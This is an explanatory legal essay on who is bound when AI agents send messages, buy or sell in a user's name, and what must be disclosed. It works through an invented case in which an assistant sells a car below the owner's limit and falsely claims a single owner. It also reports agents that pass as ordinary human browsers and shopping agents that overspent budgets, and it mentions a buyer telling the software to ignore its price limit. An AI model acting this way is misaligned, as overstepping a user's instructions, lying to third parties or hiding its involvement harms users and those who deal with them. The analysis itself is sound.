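# When AI agents speak as their principals: who is bound and what must be disclosed

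## How AI agents come to speak in a user's name

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks for a user, such as writing emails, negotiating a price or buying goods. Unlike a plain chatbot, which produces text for the user to act on, an agent can send the email or place the order itself. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) calls OpenAI's release of its first agent, Operator, on 23 January 2025 a watershed. Operator typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser much as a person would, and could order groceries, reserve a restaurant table or book a flight.

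By the autumn of 2026 such agents were ordinary consumer products. People use them to get dinner reservations, plan trips and sort overfull inboxes, according to Scripps News' *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026). In October 2026 Anthropic released an assistant named Duet to compete with those of Meta and OpenAI (Shao, 2026, *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet*). A day earlier, Fortune had reported Mark Zuckerberg's claim that more than 10 million people had used Meta's assistant, Muse. Some users don't let these assistants write for them. Siegler (2026), in *Blame My AI Agent*, describes letting Muse, Duet and OpenAI's Dots choose which emails deserve an answer but rejecting every reply they draft, partly from a wish to know "what on Earth it's actually saying to people in my name".

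Other users do let their agents send messages. These often go out under the user's name and from the user's account, so the recipient may think the user wrote them. This raises the questions of when the agent's words bind the user and what the recipient must be told. In legal terms, the user is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The third party is the person who deals with the agent, such as a buyer or the recipient of an email.

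### Three arrangements

Some agents tell third parties that they represent the user, some act through the user's logged-in account without identifying themselves, and some write in the first person as the user.

Google's telephone service is a clear case of an AI representative that announces itself. On 16 July 2025 Google said that its search engine could now phone local businesses, such as pet groomers and dry cleaners, to ask about prices and availability on a user's behalf. PYMNTS's *Google Adds AI-Powered Local Business Calling to Search* reported that the service launched in 45 US states. Google's information for business owners also covers appointment bookings and restaurant waiting times, and explains how to opt out of the calls. By November 2025 the service could also check whether a nearby shop had a product in stock (Google, 2025). The AI introduces itself as an automated Google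 system at the start of each call, a safeguard that iAfrica traces to an earlier backlash against human-sounding AI calls.

When an agent silently uses a person's account, the other party has no message to hear or read. For example, the user logs in to a shop's website, the agent clicks, and the shop's servers receive the clicks as if they were the user's. In early November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Comet, its web browser with a built-in agent, had improperly accessed customer accounts and disguised automated browsing as human activity. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, notes that Perplexity disputes the claims and presents agents as tireless shoppers that save people time.

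The dispute is partly about what an account is. Zhang and Xu (2026) observe in *Delegation Rights* that for much of the internet's history, the account holder was also the person operating the account, and platforms built their rules on that premise. An agent such as Comet claims no right of its own against the shop, but acts for someone who already has permission to do the same things by hand. The old premise leaves open whether that person may use a machine to do them.

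Comet was not unusual in failing to identify itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI for 21 of them. Six presented themselves to websites as roughly an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection, which makes their traffic resemble a person's. The researchers relied on developers' documentation and did not test how the agents behave, so the 21 could include agents that disclose they are AIs but don't document it. The index also closed before Duet existed.

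First-person writing, in which the agent writes as the user, matters most here. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude could draft and send replies to email threads in Gmail. Previously, users had to send the replies themselves. The emails come from the user's own account. By default Claude asks for approval before sending each one, and on Anthropic's plans for organisations the account's owners decide whether members may turn that step off. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* describes these controls for the sender but mentions no notice to the recipient, so unless the user adds one, the recipient sees little more than an email from a familiar address. TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* collected some uneasy reactions, including one user's fear that Claude would invent something and reveal that user's costs or a client's intellectual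 property.

Since March 2026, sellers on Facebook Marketplace have been able to switch on automatic replies, which Meta AI drafts and sends when a buyer asks whether an item is available. The replies draw on the listing's description, price and pickup location. Meta (2026) explains how sellers can preview and edit them but does not say whether buyers see any label. Other agents go further and negotiate. In January 2026, Reece (2026) relayed the programmer Simon Willison's report that Clawdbot, an agent since renamed OpenClaw, had bought a man a car by negotiating with several dealers over email.

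The three arrangements describe messages better than products, because the same product can fit more than one. A Gmail user could instruct Claude to begin every email with a line explaining that an AI assistant is writing for her, which would make Claude an announced representative. That instruction changes whether the agent speaks for its principal or as its principal. An agent speaks for Ana when it communicates openly as her representative ("I am writing on Ana's behalf"). It speaks as Ana when it uses her name and her "I", so the recipient doesn't see that a representative is involved. Silent account use is also a way of speaking as the principal, although the agent communicates through clicks.

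Engineers who work on login systems have met the same distinction. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, South (2025) writes that agents "often act indistinguishably from users", which creates security risks and leaves gaps in accountability. South proposes replacing impersonation with delegation, in which an agent should prove what the user has allowed it to do and remain identifiable as separate from the user. The proposal concerns servers that receive requests from software, but a person who receives an email is in a similar position and has fewer means of checking.

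How an agent appears to others is separate from how much the user has left to it. Rida sorts delegation into four levels:

- the agent prepares a draft or fills a shopping cart, and nothing happens until the user confirms;
- it handles low-stakes routine tasks alone, such as renewing a subscription, within limits the user has set;
- it books, buys and sometimes signs for the user, under a permission that outsiders can verify;
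- it runs a whole chain of steps across several services, from comparing offers to paying and forwarding the invoice.

By default, Claude asks for the user's confirmation before sending an email in Gmail. A user who reads and approves an email has adopted its words, much like an employer who signs a letter drafted by a secretary, and few people would find it strange to hold the user to them. The hard cases are those in which the agent writes as the user and nobody reads the message before it is sent.

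### Principal, agent and third party

The law of agency governs acting through others. Its standard American summary, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), as quoted by Kolt, defines agency as a relationship between two persons, a principal and an agent. The principal shows assent to having the agent act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents to do so. A legal agent is someone in that relationship who has the power to change the principal's legal position. The term "AI agent" comes from computing and does not imply that status. Under the prevailing rule, software cannot be a legal agent because the definition requires both parties to be persons.

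A principal instructs an agent, for example to sell a car for no less than a certain sum, and the agent negotiates with a third party. When a representative openly makes a contract within her powers, it normally binds the principal and the third party, and the representative is not a party to it.

Suppose that Ana asks a friend to sell her car, and the friend tells a buyer named Ben that she is selling it for Ana. Ben then knows that he is not talking to the owner and that the friend's authority may be limited. He can ask what the limits are, or call Ana. If the friend describes the car's history, he can wonder how much she knows about it. If the friend exceeds Ana's instructions, she is a person whom Ana or Ben may be able to hold responsible.

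Most of agency law developed around visible representatives of this kind. It has also long covered concealment, typically of the principal. A principal is undisclosed when the third party doesn't know they exist because the agent seems to be acting for itself. Some AI products conceal the principal's identity in a related way. Fortune (2025) described CarEdge, a car-buying service whose AI negotiator deals with dealers from an alias email address and telephone number, keeping the customer anonymous until they are ready to buy. An agent that writes as its user instead conceals its own involvement, so the third party thinks they are dealing directly with the principal.

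When the agent is hidden from the third party, the questions of binding and disclosure become hard to separate. Many of the rules on when a representative binds a principal depend on what the third party could reasonably believe, and disclosure changes that. If Ben learns that an AI assistant is handling the sale, he has some reason to ask whether Ana has approved the price. Otherwise, the question will not occur to him, and it would be odd to blame him for not asking it.

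Who is bound also affects the case for disclosure. If the law held Ana to everything sent from her account, Ben's bargain would be safe whether or not he knew about the software. The reason to tell him would then have to be something else, such as his interest in weighing a machine's claims about a car differently from an owner's, or in not dealing with a machine at all. If Ana could escape the deal by blaming the assistant, Ben would need to know about the assistant before he relied on the emails.

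Disclosure comes in two kinds that are easily confused. AI disclosure tells people that they are dealing with an AI system, and principal disclosure tells them on whose behalf it is acting. On 8 September 2026 the writer Jonas Kgomo received an email offering a short memo on how to position a publishing tool. It was signed by Christopher, an AI agent on iLands, a service whose agents can have their own email addresses. The AI disclosure was complete, but Kgomo could not tell whether a person was using software to make contact or the software had decided to, and wondered in *When the Senders Are Machines* "who would take responsibility for the exchange". An email that an agent writes as Ana has the opposite gap, because it is signed with her name and nothing indicates that she did not write it.

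### Ana, Ben and the car

An invented case helps to compare the rules. Ana wants to sell her car. She gives her AI assistant access to her email account and tells it to sell for no less than $9,000. Ben writes to ask about the car, and the assistant answers from Ana's address, in the first person and under her name. While bargaining, it falsely tells him that the car has had one owner, and it then agrees to sell him the car for $8,200. Ana has not told Ben about the $9,000 limit, and nothing in the emails suggests to him that anyone but Ana is writing.

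The first question is whether Ana has a contract with Ben at $8,200. She had forbidden a sale at that price, but the acceptance came from her account and under her name. It may matter that Ben had no way to discover her limit, or that Ana connected the assistant to her email. It may also matter whether she reads the thread the next morning and protests at once, lets a week go by, or takes Ben's deposit.

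Ana did not write the sentence about the single owner and may not have known it was in the email. Is it still her statement, and does the answer change if she knew the car's true history and never told the assistant? If Ben paid too much because he believed the sentence, the loss could fall on Ana, on the company that built the assistant, or on Ben.

Ben may also have been entitled to know that software was writing to him. The duty to tell him might lie with Ana, the assistant's developer or the email service. Whether anyone had this duty, and who, could depend on where Ana and Ben live and whether Ana is a private seller or a dealer. A notice might have made little difference, because Ben might have bargained the same way or already sensed from the prose that Ana had not written it. An experiment called the Personal Imitation Game tests this kind of guess.

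## Why the law treats software as a tool and its words as the user's

Ana's assistant is not her agent in law, even though it takes instructions from her, bargains with Ben and closes a deal much as a human agent would. The Restatement (Third) of Agency reserves that role for persons, and a comment to its § 1.04 expressly excludes computer programs as principals and as agents.

A program cannot be a legal agent because it cannot hold rights or owe obligations. Ability has little to do with it. Deborah DeMott, who was in charge of drafting the Restatement as its Reporter, notes in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that a minor can serve as an agent, and can bind a principal to a contract that the minor could not have made alone. Ana's teenage nephew could therefore be her agent for the sale, though her assistant could not. DeMott classes the program with the typewriter, the calculator and the fax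 machine, as an instrument of whoever uses it.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, point out a practical problem with treating software as a legal agent, which is that agency law disciplines agents through penalties. A human agent who exceeds her authority may become personally liable on the deal, lose pay or owe damages. Software can't suffer these losses, so the threat of them doesn't deter it. Desai and Riedl would use agency law only by analogy, as a list of harms that engineers should design against.

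This creates a problem for Ana's deal. A contract needs two parties who intend to make it, and nobody on Ana's side looked at Ben's offer before the assistant accepted it.

### Contracts that no human reviewed

American lawmakers dealt with that problem long before AI assistants existed. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws that takes effect only where a state enacts it. Every state except New York has enacted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an overview by the law firm Proskauer. UETA covers private sales as well as business ones. Its drafters give the example of Alice, who sells Bob her car for $2,000 through an internet auction site. It applies only if the parties have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer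 that agreement from their conduct.

Under UETA, software like Ana's assistant is an "electronic agent", a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a human reviewing each step. An assistant whose every draft Ana approved would fall outside the definition. Despite the name, the drafters' comment describes an electronic agent as a machine and a tool.

Under § 14, an electronic agent can form a contract with a human being or with another electronic agent. Two electronic agents can do so even if no individual knew what they were doing. The drafters explain that the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. Ana supplied that intention when she set the assistant to work, so she cannot escape the sale merely by proving that she was asleep when it accepted Ben's offer.

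Section 14 does not settle whose contract it is. That is a matter of attribution, the rule that decides whose act an electronic message or signature counts as. Under § 9, a message is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", and anyone may prove this in any manner. The comment adds that a person's acts include those of her human agents and those of her electronic agent. It offers three examples:

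- a person types her own name in an emailed purchase order;
- her employee, acting with authority, types her name for her;
- her computer, programmed to reorder goods when the stock data fall within certain limits, issues an order with her name on it.

In every one of them the order and the signature are hers.

Ana's acceptance at $8,200 most resembles the order from the stockroom computer. It came from a program she had connected to her email and told to sell the car. The "Ana" at the bottom can count as her signature even though she did not type it, since the drafters treat the name on the computer's order the same way. The signature matters because American law generally requires a signed writing for a sale of goods at this price.

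The stockroom example doesn't fit Ana's case exactly, because the computer stayed within its limits and her assistant broke one. She could argue that a sale below $9,000 was not her act. But in the comment the drafters mention authority only for the employee, and elsewhere they write that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results, because the tool has no will of its own. On that reading, an assistant that ignores a price limit is a faulty tool, and the email is still Ana's. That seems the better reading, but the stockroom example doesn't prove it.

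The answer would be different if a thief had guessed Ana's password and sold Ben the car in identical emails. Those emails would not be Ana's act, and she could defend herself by proving the forgery. Section 9 therefore requires a link between the person and the message beyond the account it came from. In the original story, that link is Ana's decision to use the assistant.

Attribution also leaves the ordinary defences of contract law in place, including mistake. UETA § 10 has a special rule on errors, but it would help Ben rather than Ana. If Ben typed $82,000 when he meant $8,200, and the assistant gave him no chance to correct it, he could undo the error, provided he reported it promptly, returned whatever he had received and had not benefited from it. When the electronic agent itself makes the error, the drafters generally leave the matter to the law of mistake.

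The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2004), covers interstate and foreign commerce and allows states to substitute UETA for its main rules. It forbids courts to reject a contract solely because electronic agents took part in making it, but only if the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not define attribution, so courts must look to other law, usually § 9 of UETA, which leaves the existing attribution rules unchanged. Attribution therefore depends largely on a comment by UETA's drafters that the software is the user's tool, and such comments guide courts but do not bind them.

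The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), which the United Nations' commission on international trade law adopted in July 2024, offers legislatures a clearer text. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute what an automated system does. If they have not agreed, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. A surprising outcome alone does not defeat attribution. The Model Law also expressly covers non-deterministic systems, which can respond differently to the same input. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting contract terms for businesses that use automated systems, in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*.

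Under Article 8, the other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin recalls a man who persuaded a General Motors dealer's chatbot to sell him a new car for one dollar. He could hardly have believed that the dealer expected this. Ben is in a much better position, because $8,200 looks like the result of ordinary haggling and he has never heard of the $9,000 limit. Article 8 would therefore not release Ana.

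Users may also find it increasingly hard to show that they could not have expected an assistant to overstep. Gilbert + Tobin describe a study of agents shopping for mobile phones, in which about one purchase in ten was well above the user's maximum budget. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that, for the purposes of liability for harm, published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions make this kind of harm foreseeable, even if nobody could predict the particular act. If courts read Article 8 the same way, it will protect users only from quite bizarre behaviour.

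### Quoine v B2C2: whose knowledge counts

Some contract rules depend on what a party knew. In Singapore, for example, a contract can be void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Court of Appeal had to apply that rule to trades that programs had made with each other.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. According to Gilbert + Tobin, a technical fault cut the exchange off from outside market prices. The program used by B2C2, a firm trading there, switched to a fallback price set in advance. The disruption also triggered margin calls, which are demands that traders who have borrowed money cover their possible losses. Software then closed those traders' positions at the best price available on the exchange, which was B2C2's fallback. B2C2 sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate and received bitcoin worth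 millions of dollars.

When Quoine discovered the trades, it cancelled them. It argued that human traders would have noticed the absurd price, and that the court should treat the programs like legal agents and impute their "knowledge" to the people using them. The court refused because the programs were deterministic: they always produced the same output from the same input, and they had done exactly what their programmers wrote. The court called them "mere machines" with no minds of their own, and so it considered the programmer's knowledge instead. It rejected the defence of mistake, and Quoine lost.

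The reasoning is sensible for software of that kind. The programmer of a deterministic trading program makes its decisions in advance, including what to do when market data disappear. Asking what the programmer knew is therefore a way of asking about the human judgment behind the trade.

Nobody decided in advance what Ana's assistant would do. The engineers who trained the underlying model had never heard of Ana, Ben or the car, and none of them wrote the sentence about a single owner. B2C2's programmer worked for B2C2, but the company that supplied Ana's assistant has no part in the sale. Ana knows the car but has not read the emails.

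After a week of haggling at around $8,000, Ben mistypes his offer as $82,000, and Ana's assistant accepts at once. Any human seller would have noticed the extra zero. But if the court considers only what the programmer knew, Ben would lose under the general law of mistake, because Ana had left the reading to a machine and no one on her side knew about the error. He may then have to pay, although in most American states § 10 of UETA might rescue him if he met its conditions.

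Jonathan Mance, dissenting in *Quoine*, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have realised about the price. His test doesn't require a court to establish what the software or the people behind it knew, so it works equally well for a trading script and a language model. Article 8 of the Model Law is similar, since it includes what a party could reasonably be expected to have known. The court's search for the programmer's knowledge probably can't work for unscripted software, though its description of programs as machines can still apply.

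UETA's comment on its definition of "electronic agent" assumes that such an agent can act only within its preset programming. But it adds that artificial intelligence might produce agents able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly. The comment does not address whether such software would still be a tool.

### Tool or agent

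The practical case for the tool theory is strong. Ana chose the assistant, benefits from it and can require it to ask before sending anything. Ben has no control over it, so it makes sense for her to bear the risk of its mistakes.

Treating software as a tool also prevents users from blaming the machine. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The court in Amazon's suit against Perplexity also called the AI assistant a tool. Agency law sometimes excuses an employer when an employee injures someone while on a "frolic" of his own. DeMott denies that a malfunctioning program is comparable, even if neither its designer nor its user anticipated how it would fail. Desai and Riedl worry that talking about software as though it were human could lead to legal personhood and liability shields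 for it, which would reduce accountability.

The obvious weakness in comparing AI agents to typewriters is that typewriters don't negotiate. When a fax machine garbles a price, the sender still had a specific price in mind, but if Ana had told her assistant only to "get a decent offer", she would have had no particular price in mind. The legal scholar Lauren Scholz, whom Gilbert + Tobin quote, argues that such vague instructions do not show the intention needed for a contractual promise.

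Matthew Oliver, another scholar they quote, argues that the user can be bound without treating the program as an agent. On his account, anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts is making an open offer to deal on whatever terms the program proposes. The user need not have the terms in mind, because she has committed herself to the process that produces them. This works well for a shop with a visible sales bot. It is less convincing for Ana, because an offer has to be communicated and Ben does not know there is a program whose terms she might be accepting in advance.

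The rival view is that courts should borrow the law of agency. Its best-known defenders, Samir Chopra and Laurence White, argue in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that treating sophisticated programs as legal agents would give courts a well-developed body of rules that protects both users and the people who deal with them. The main attraction is the concept of authority, which would tie Ana's liability to what she told the assistant to do and what she led other people to believe, instead of making her answer for every output. Her instructions are also probably on record, unlike many conversations between employers and employees.

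Chopra and White expect that the law will eventually have to recognise increasingly independent agents as persons. Scholz instead proposes that courts treat algorithms as "constructive agents", applying agency rules to hold companies to their contracts without regarding the algorithms as persons. This would get around the Restatement's definition, but not Oliver's objection that doctrines such as mistake and bad faith would require judges and juries to decide what a program believed or intended. Even if that were possible, it would be difficult, unpredictable and expensive.

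A buyer let down by a human agent's unauthorised sale can usually claim against the agent, but a program has no assets and nobody can sue it. Unless the law made the program's developer liable instead, applying agency law to software would protect users partly at the expense of people like Ben.

The two theories give different answers in a small variation on Ana's story. Suppose the assistant introduces itself to Ben as software selling a car for Ana. While bargaining, it finds her trailer mentioned in an old email and sells him that too, for a fair $600. Ana never told it to sell the trailer and never told Ben that it could.

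Under the tool theory, the email about the trailer is as much Ana's act as the emails about the car. The price gives Ben no reason for suspicion, so neither Article 8 nor the law of mistake is likely to help her, and she has to hand the trailer over. Under agency law, the assistant had no actual authority over the trailer. Ana could still be bound by apparent authority if her own conduct had led Ben to believe it did, but only the assistant told him the trailer was for sale. So Ana keeps the trailer, and Ben has no agent to sue.

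The result under agency law is tolerable here because Ben knew he was dealing with a representative and could have asked Ana about the trailer. That justification does not apply when the assistant writes as Ana, and the case for treating its words as hers is strongest there.

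## What the user authorised before the act or approved after it

If the assistant is only a tool, Ana's instructions to it matter little to Ben, because the emails are her act whatever she told it to do. If a court borrows agency law instead, it starts with her instructions. A sale within the assistant's authority binds her, and one outside it binds her only if her own conduct led Ben to believe the assistant had authority or she approved the deal afterwards. Her later approval may matter even under the tool theory, since a seller who reads the thread and then spends the money will struggle to deny the sale.

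### Express and implied authority

Actual authority is power to bind the principal that comes from what the principal told the agent, expressly or by implication. Under § 2.01 of the Restatement, which appears in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), the agent must actually and reasonably believe when she acts, based on what the principal has communicated to her, that the principal wants her to do this.

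Under § 2.02, an agent's authority extends to acts that the principal's instructions imply. Desai and Riedl cite a Texas federal case in which authority to recruit workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to arrange their housing and transport. By the same reasoning, an assistant with authority to sell Ana's car could answer questions about its mileage and arrange a viewing. It probably couldn't let Ben pay over two years, because private sellers rarely give credit.

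Desai and Riedl give the example of an office assistant whose boss hands over a document at 3 p.m., says it must reach a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. The assistant likely had authority to choose the expensive service, because the boss said the matter was urgent and never mentioned price.

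Because the test applies at the moment of acting, authority can end without anyone withdrawing it. Under § 3.09, it ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should conclude the principal would no longer agree. If a dealer emailed Ana that her new car would arrive four months late, a human agent who saw the email would probably check whether she still wanted to sell the old one. Ana's AI assistant might carry on selling, even though it has access to the same inbox.

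### Under-specified goals

Nobody can list in advance everything that an agent should and shouldn't do. Desai and Riedl argue that lawyers and computer scientists have both had to deal with this problem. Engineers call a goal under-specified when it leaves out things that its author cares about. If a program's only goal is to win at chess, and it can act beyond the board, it might distract its opponent and make illegal moves in the meantime. Desai and Riedl also cite an agent that is asked to order the ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and buys a plane ticket to Japan.

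Lawyers use implied authority to fill gaps in a principal's instructions, and engineers try to fill them with value alignment, which means training a system to act on people's actual preferences and values.

Comparing an AI agent to a human shopper works well for ordinary purchases. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, mention a shopping agent that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. A user who asks for eggs presumably wants the best available price, but just after an outbreak of bird flu that price may be high, and the agent has to weigh it against coming back without a staple food. A human shopper would face the same choice, and a court could judge both by what was reasonable that day.

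The comparison is less useful for Ana's car. "No less than $9,000" was a clear limit, and the assistant broke it. Better training may make such failures rarer, but implied authority concerns what an instruction leaves open, and this instruction left nothing open.

Alignment and authority are also judged by different standards. According to Riedl and Desai, developers have largely settled on training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, which are general standards for all users, whereas authority depends on what a particular principal communicated to a particular agent. Suppose the assistant has read Ana's overdue bills and accepts $8,200, which is below her limit, because she needs cash by Friday. It may have served her well, but it had no authority to accept that price.

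The consequences differ too. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, an employer lets an agent spend up to $100 on a courier, and she spends $150. If she had no authority to spend the extra $50, she owes it to the employer, but Ana can't recover $800 from her assistant.

### Whose understanding counts

A program has no beliefs in the legal sense, so a court cannot apply the half of the § 2.01 test that depends on what the agent believes. To use the test anyway, a court would need a substitute for that belief.

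The assistant's own record is one possible source of evidence about what it believed. Many agents produce written reasoning before they act, and Ana's might contain a line such as "the car has been listed for three weeks, so a lower price is acceptable". Treating that line as a belief would be risky. It may not reflect what produced the email, and if it did, the model's trained habit of compromising would partly determine how much authority Ana had given.

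An agent who reasonably misreads an ambiguous instruction still has actual authority. If the court instead asked what Ana privately meant, she could narrow her instructions after a bad deal, which agency law does not let human principals do.

The best substitute is probably the remaining half of the test, which is how a reasonable person with the same information would have understood Ana's instructions. Desai and Riedl phrase the test for the courier in much this way. But "the same information" would include everything in the inbox that the assistant could search, which is more than most human agents ever see. The reasonable person could also ask Ana a question at any hour and wait for the answer. The office assistant had to guess because the boss was on the phone. Guessing is less reasonable when asking takes only a few seconds, so implied authority should be narrower for software that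 can easily check with its user.

### Three ways to tell an assistant to sell a car

Ana's actual instruction, to sell for no less than $9,000, gives no authority to sell for $8,200. A human agent who sold at that price would also breach the duty in § 8.09 to follow the principal's lawful instructions.

If she had written "get about $9,000", the answer would depend on context. Few people would object to $8,900, but $8,200 is arguable because it is about 9% below her figure. It would be easier to justify if Ben's was the only offer in a month, and harder if another buyer had offered $8,800 that morning. Under a comment to § 2.02, it is also relevant that the principal knew of similar acts and went along with them. So if the assistant had earlier sold her bicycle for 10% less than "about $500" and she had thanked it, the assistant could more reasonably read "about" the same way for the car.

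"Get rid of the car" is the broadest of these instructions, and it easily covers a sale at $8,200. Desai and Riedl use the Restatement's illustrations to make the point that a principal who grants wide discretion may regret it but is bound by any reasonable use of it. But if the assistant gave the car to a scrapyard while Ben's offer was waiting in the inbox, Ana could say that no reasonable person would have understood her to want that.

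The vaguer the instructions, therefore, the more this test favours Ben over Ana. But Ben doesn't know the instructions exist, so if this were the only test, his contract would depend on the wording of a chat he has never seen.

### When Ana can escape because of a mistake

If a court treats the emails as Ana's own act, as UETA probably requires, lack of authority no longer helps her. She would have to argue that the sale was a mistake.

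Section 10 of UETA has two rules that allow a party to undo an electronic error, but neither applies to Ana. The first applies when the parties have agreed on a security procedure for catching errors and one of them fails to use it, and Ana and Ben agreed on no such procedure. The second covers only an individual's own error in dealing with someone else's software. It could help Ben if he typed an extra zero, but Ana made no such error. If Ben had also been using an assistant, the second rule would have protected neither of them from an error by the software, because no individual would have made it. Ana therefore has to rely on the general law of mistake.

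The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's summary of contract law, allows a party to escape a contract because of her own mistake only if the mistake concerned a basic assumption on which she made the contract, made the exchange materially worse for her, and was not a risk she bore. In addition, either enforcement must be unconscionable, or the other party must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it.

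Ana fails several of these conditions. Her mistake was to assume that her assistant would obey her, which has little to do with the car. She allowed it to send emails without showing them to her, so a court would probably say that she took the risk. Losing $800 on a $9,000 car is nowhere near unconscionable, and Ben had no reason to suspect anything.

Ana could escape the deal if the email thread had been slightly different. If Ben had offered $9,200 and the reply was "Great, $8,200 it is", he would have known at once that something had gone wrong. The same might be true if the assistant had pasted its instructions into an email, so that he read "do not accept less than $9,000" just before it accepted less. If Ben had guessed that he was writing to software and told it to ignore its price limit, he could hardly claim to have relied on Ana's agreement. In each case Ana escapes because of what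 Ben knew, since the assistant's disobedience alone would not release her.

Some businesses accept the losses from their AI tools' mistakes. Desai and Riedl cite a New York Times report from April 2026 about a founder who used AI tools to build a shop, write its advertisements and answer customers. When the software quoted wrong prices, he honoured them, and he kept testing the software to prevent further errors. A company with many sales can treat such losses as a running cost, but Ana has only one car and can't spread a loss across other sales.

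### Approving the deal afterwards

Ratification is a principal's later approval of an unauthorised act, which makes the act binding as if it had been authorised from the start. As DeMott explains in *Ratification*, the doctrine is a compromise between binding the principal only to what she has consented to and protecting the third party, who could suffer because the principal can decide late. Sections 4.01 to 4.07 of the Restatement set out the detailed rules.

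A principal can approve a deal in words, or by conduct that makes sense only if she accepts it. In the United States, England and France, she does not have to tell the third party. If Ana typed "fine, good enough" to her assistant when she read about the $8,200, that could ratify the deal even though Ben never saw the message, and her chat history would prove it. German and South African law require her to tell either the agent or the third party, and Dutch law requires her to tell the third party.

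DeMott notes that a principal's silence does not normally show consent, even if she knows all the facts. It may do so if the other party has learned from past dealings to expect a prompt objection, or if the principal keeps what she gained from the deal. Ana and Ben have no past dealings, so a week of silence would prove little if no money had changed hands.

Approval must also cover the whole transaction. Ana can't approve the sale to Ben but insist on $9,000, because he never agreed to that price. She also can't accept the price but disown the statement about the single owner. Under a comment to § 4.07, a principal who ratifies a contract takes on the legal consequences of the unauthorised statements that persuaded the other party to sign.

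DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option. The principal can watch the market and approve only if the deal still looks good. If someone offers Ana $10,000 on Saturday, she can reject the sale to Ben as unauthorised. If nobody does, she can approve it on Sunday and hold him to it. Legal systems limit this advantage in several ways:

- Under the American Restatement, the third party may withdraw before the principal ratifies, and a ratification comes too late if changed circumstances have made it unfair to him. English law does not let him withdraw.
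- In Germany he may demand an answer, and two weeks of silence count as a refusal.
- The UNIDROIT (2016) principles, a set of model rules for international commercial contracts, let him set a reasonable deadline. If he neither knew nor should have known that authority was lacking, he may also refuse to be bound, provided he does so before the principal ratifies.

Ben can use these rights only if he learns that an agent acted without authority. He thinks he bought a car from Ana on Tuesday, so he won't demand that she confirm what he believes she wrote, and he may turn down another car while she waits for a better offer. The limits on ratification protect him from being held to the deal too late, but they don't entitle him to the car if she rejects the deal. He needs attribution or the rules on appearances to claim the car.

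### Ana banks the money

Suppose Ben pays by cheque and Ana reads the whole thread before she deposits the cheque. She knows that the price is below her limit, and she has seen the claim about one owner. If she deposits the cheque and says nothing, she has ratified the sale.

Later approval can bind a person even to a forgery of their own signature, as the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Rakestraw v. Rodrigues* (1972) shows. William Rakestraw signed his wife Joyce's name to a $75,000 promissory note, and to a deed that pledged her land as security, to raise money for a supermarket. Joyce learned of the forgeries within days of endorsing the loan cheque. A lawyer told her to report them, but she did not. She claimed to own the supermarket, asked for shares and went there every day, while its company paid over $3,600 in taxes on her land. She objected three years later, after the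 business and the marriage had failed and the lender's side had sued. The court held that she had ratified the forgeries in the hope of profiting from them.

Joyce argued that she'd had no real choice, because the money was already gone when she found out. The court answered that she could have told the lender the signatures weren't hers, whether or not she could repay anything. Ana's position is easier, since she can tear up the cheque. But the court also accepted that an approval doesn't count if the person gives it only to reduce a loss the agent caused. If Ben had already collected the car and sold it to a stranger, Ana might bank Ben's cheque only to avoid losing both the car and the money.

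The decision could also worry users with complaints about their software. Joyce had won $30,000 from Rodrigues, a business associate who had helped get the deed notarised, but she lost the award because her ratification released him. A developer might argue by analogy that a user who knowingly keeps the proceeds of an unauthorised sale gives up her complaint about the assistant. The analogy is imperfect, because Rodrigues was a person who could become Joyce's agent.

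In the other ending, Ana deposits the cheque without opening the thread. Ratification requires knowledge of the material facts. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, requires a conscious decision to approve, made with full knowledge of all relevant events, so her deposit does not count as approval under that standard.

Yet the cheque itself gives Ana reason to think her car has been sold, since she knows it is for sale and the $8,200 came from a stranger. *Necessity Of Full Knowledge Of Facts*, part of an old treatise on contracts by Page, states that a principal ratifies a sale by receiving money that he had no reason to think came from anything other than the sale. Ana might think the cheque is a first instalment, but an honest seller would probably check.

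Under section 4.06 of the Restatement, a principal who lacks knowledge of material facts is not bound if she was unaware that she lacked it. Someone who decides not to open the thread knows she hasn't read it, so a court may conclude that she accepted the risk. Ana therefore probably loses on the price in this ending too.

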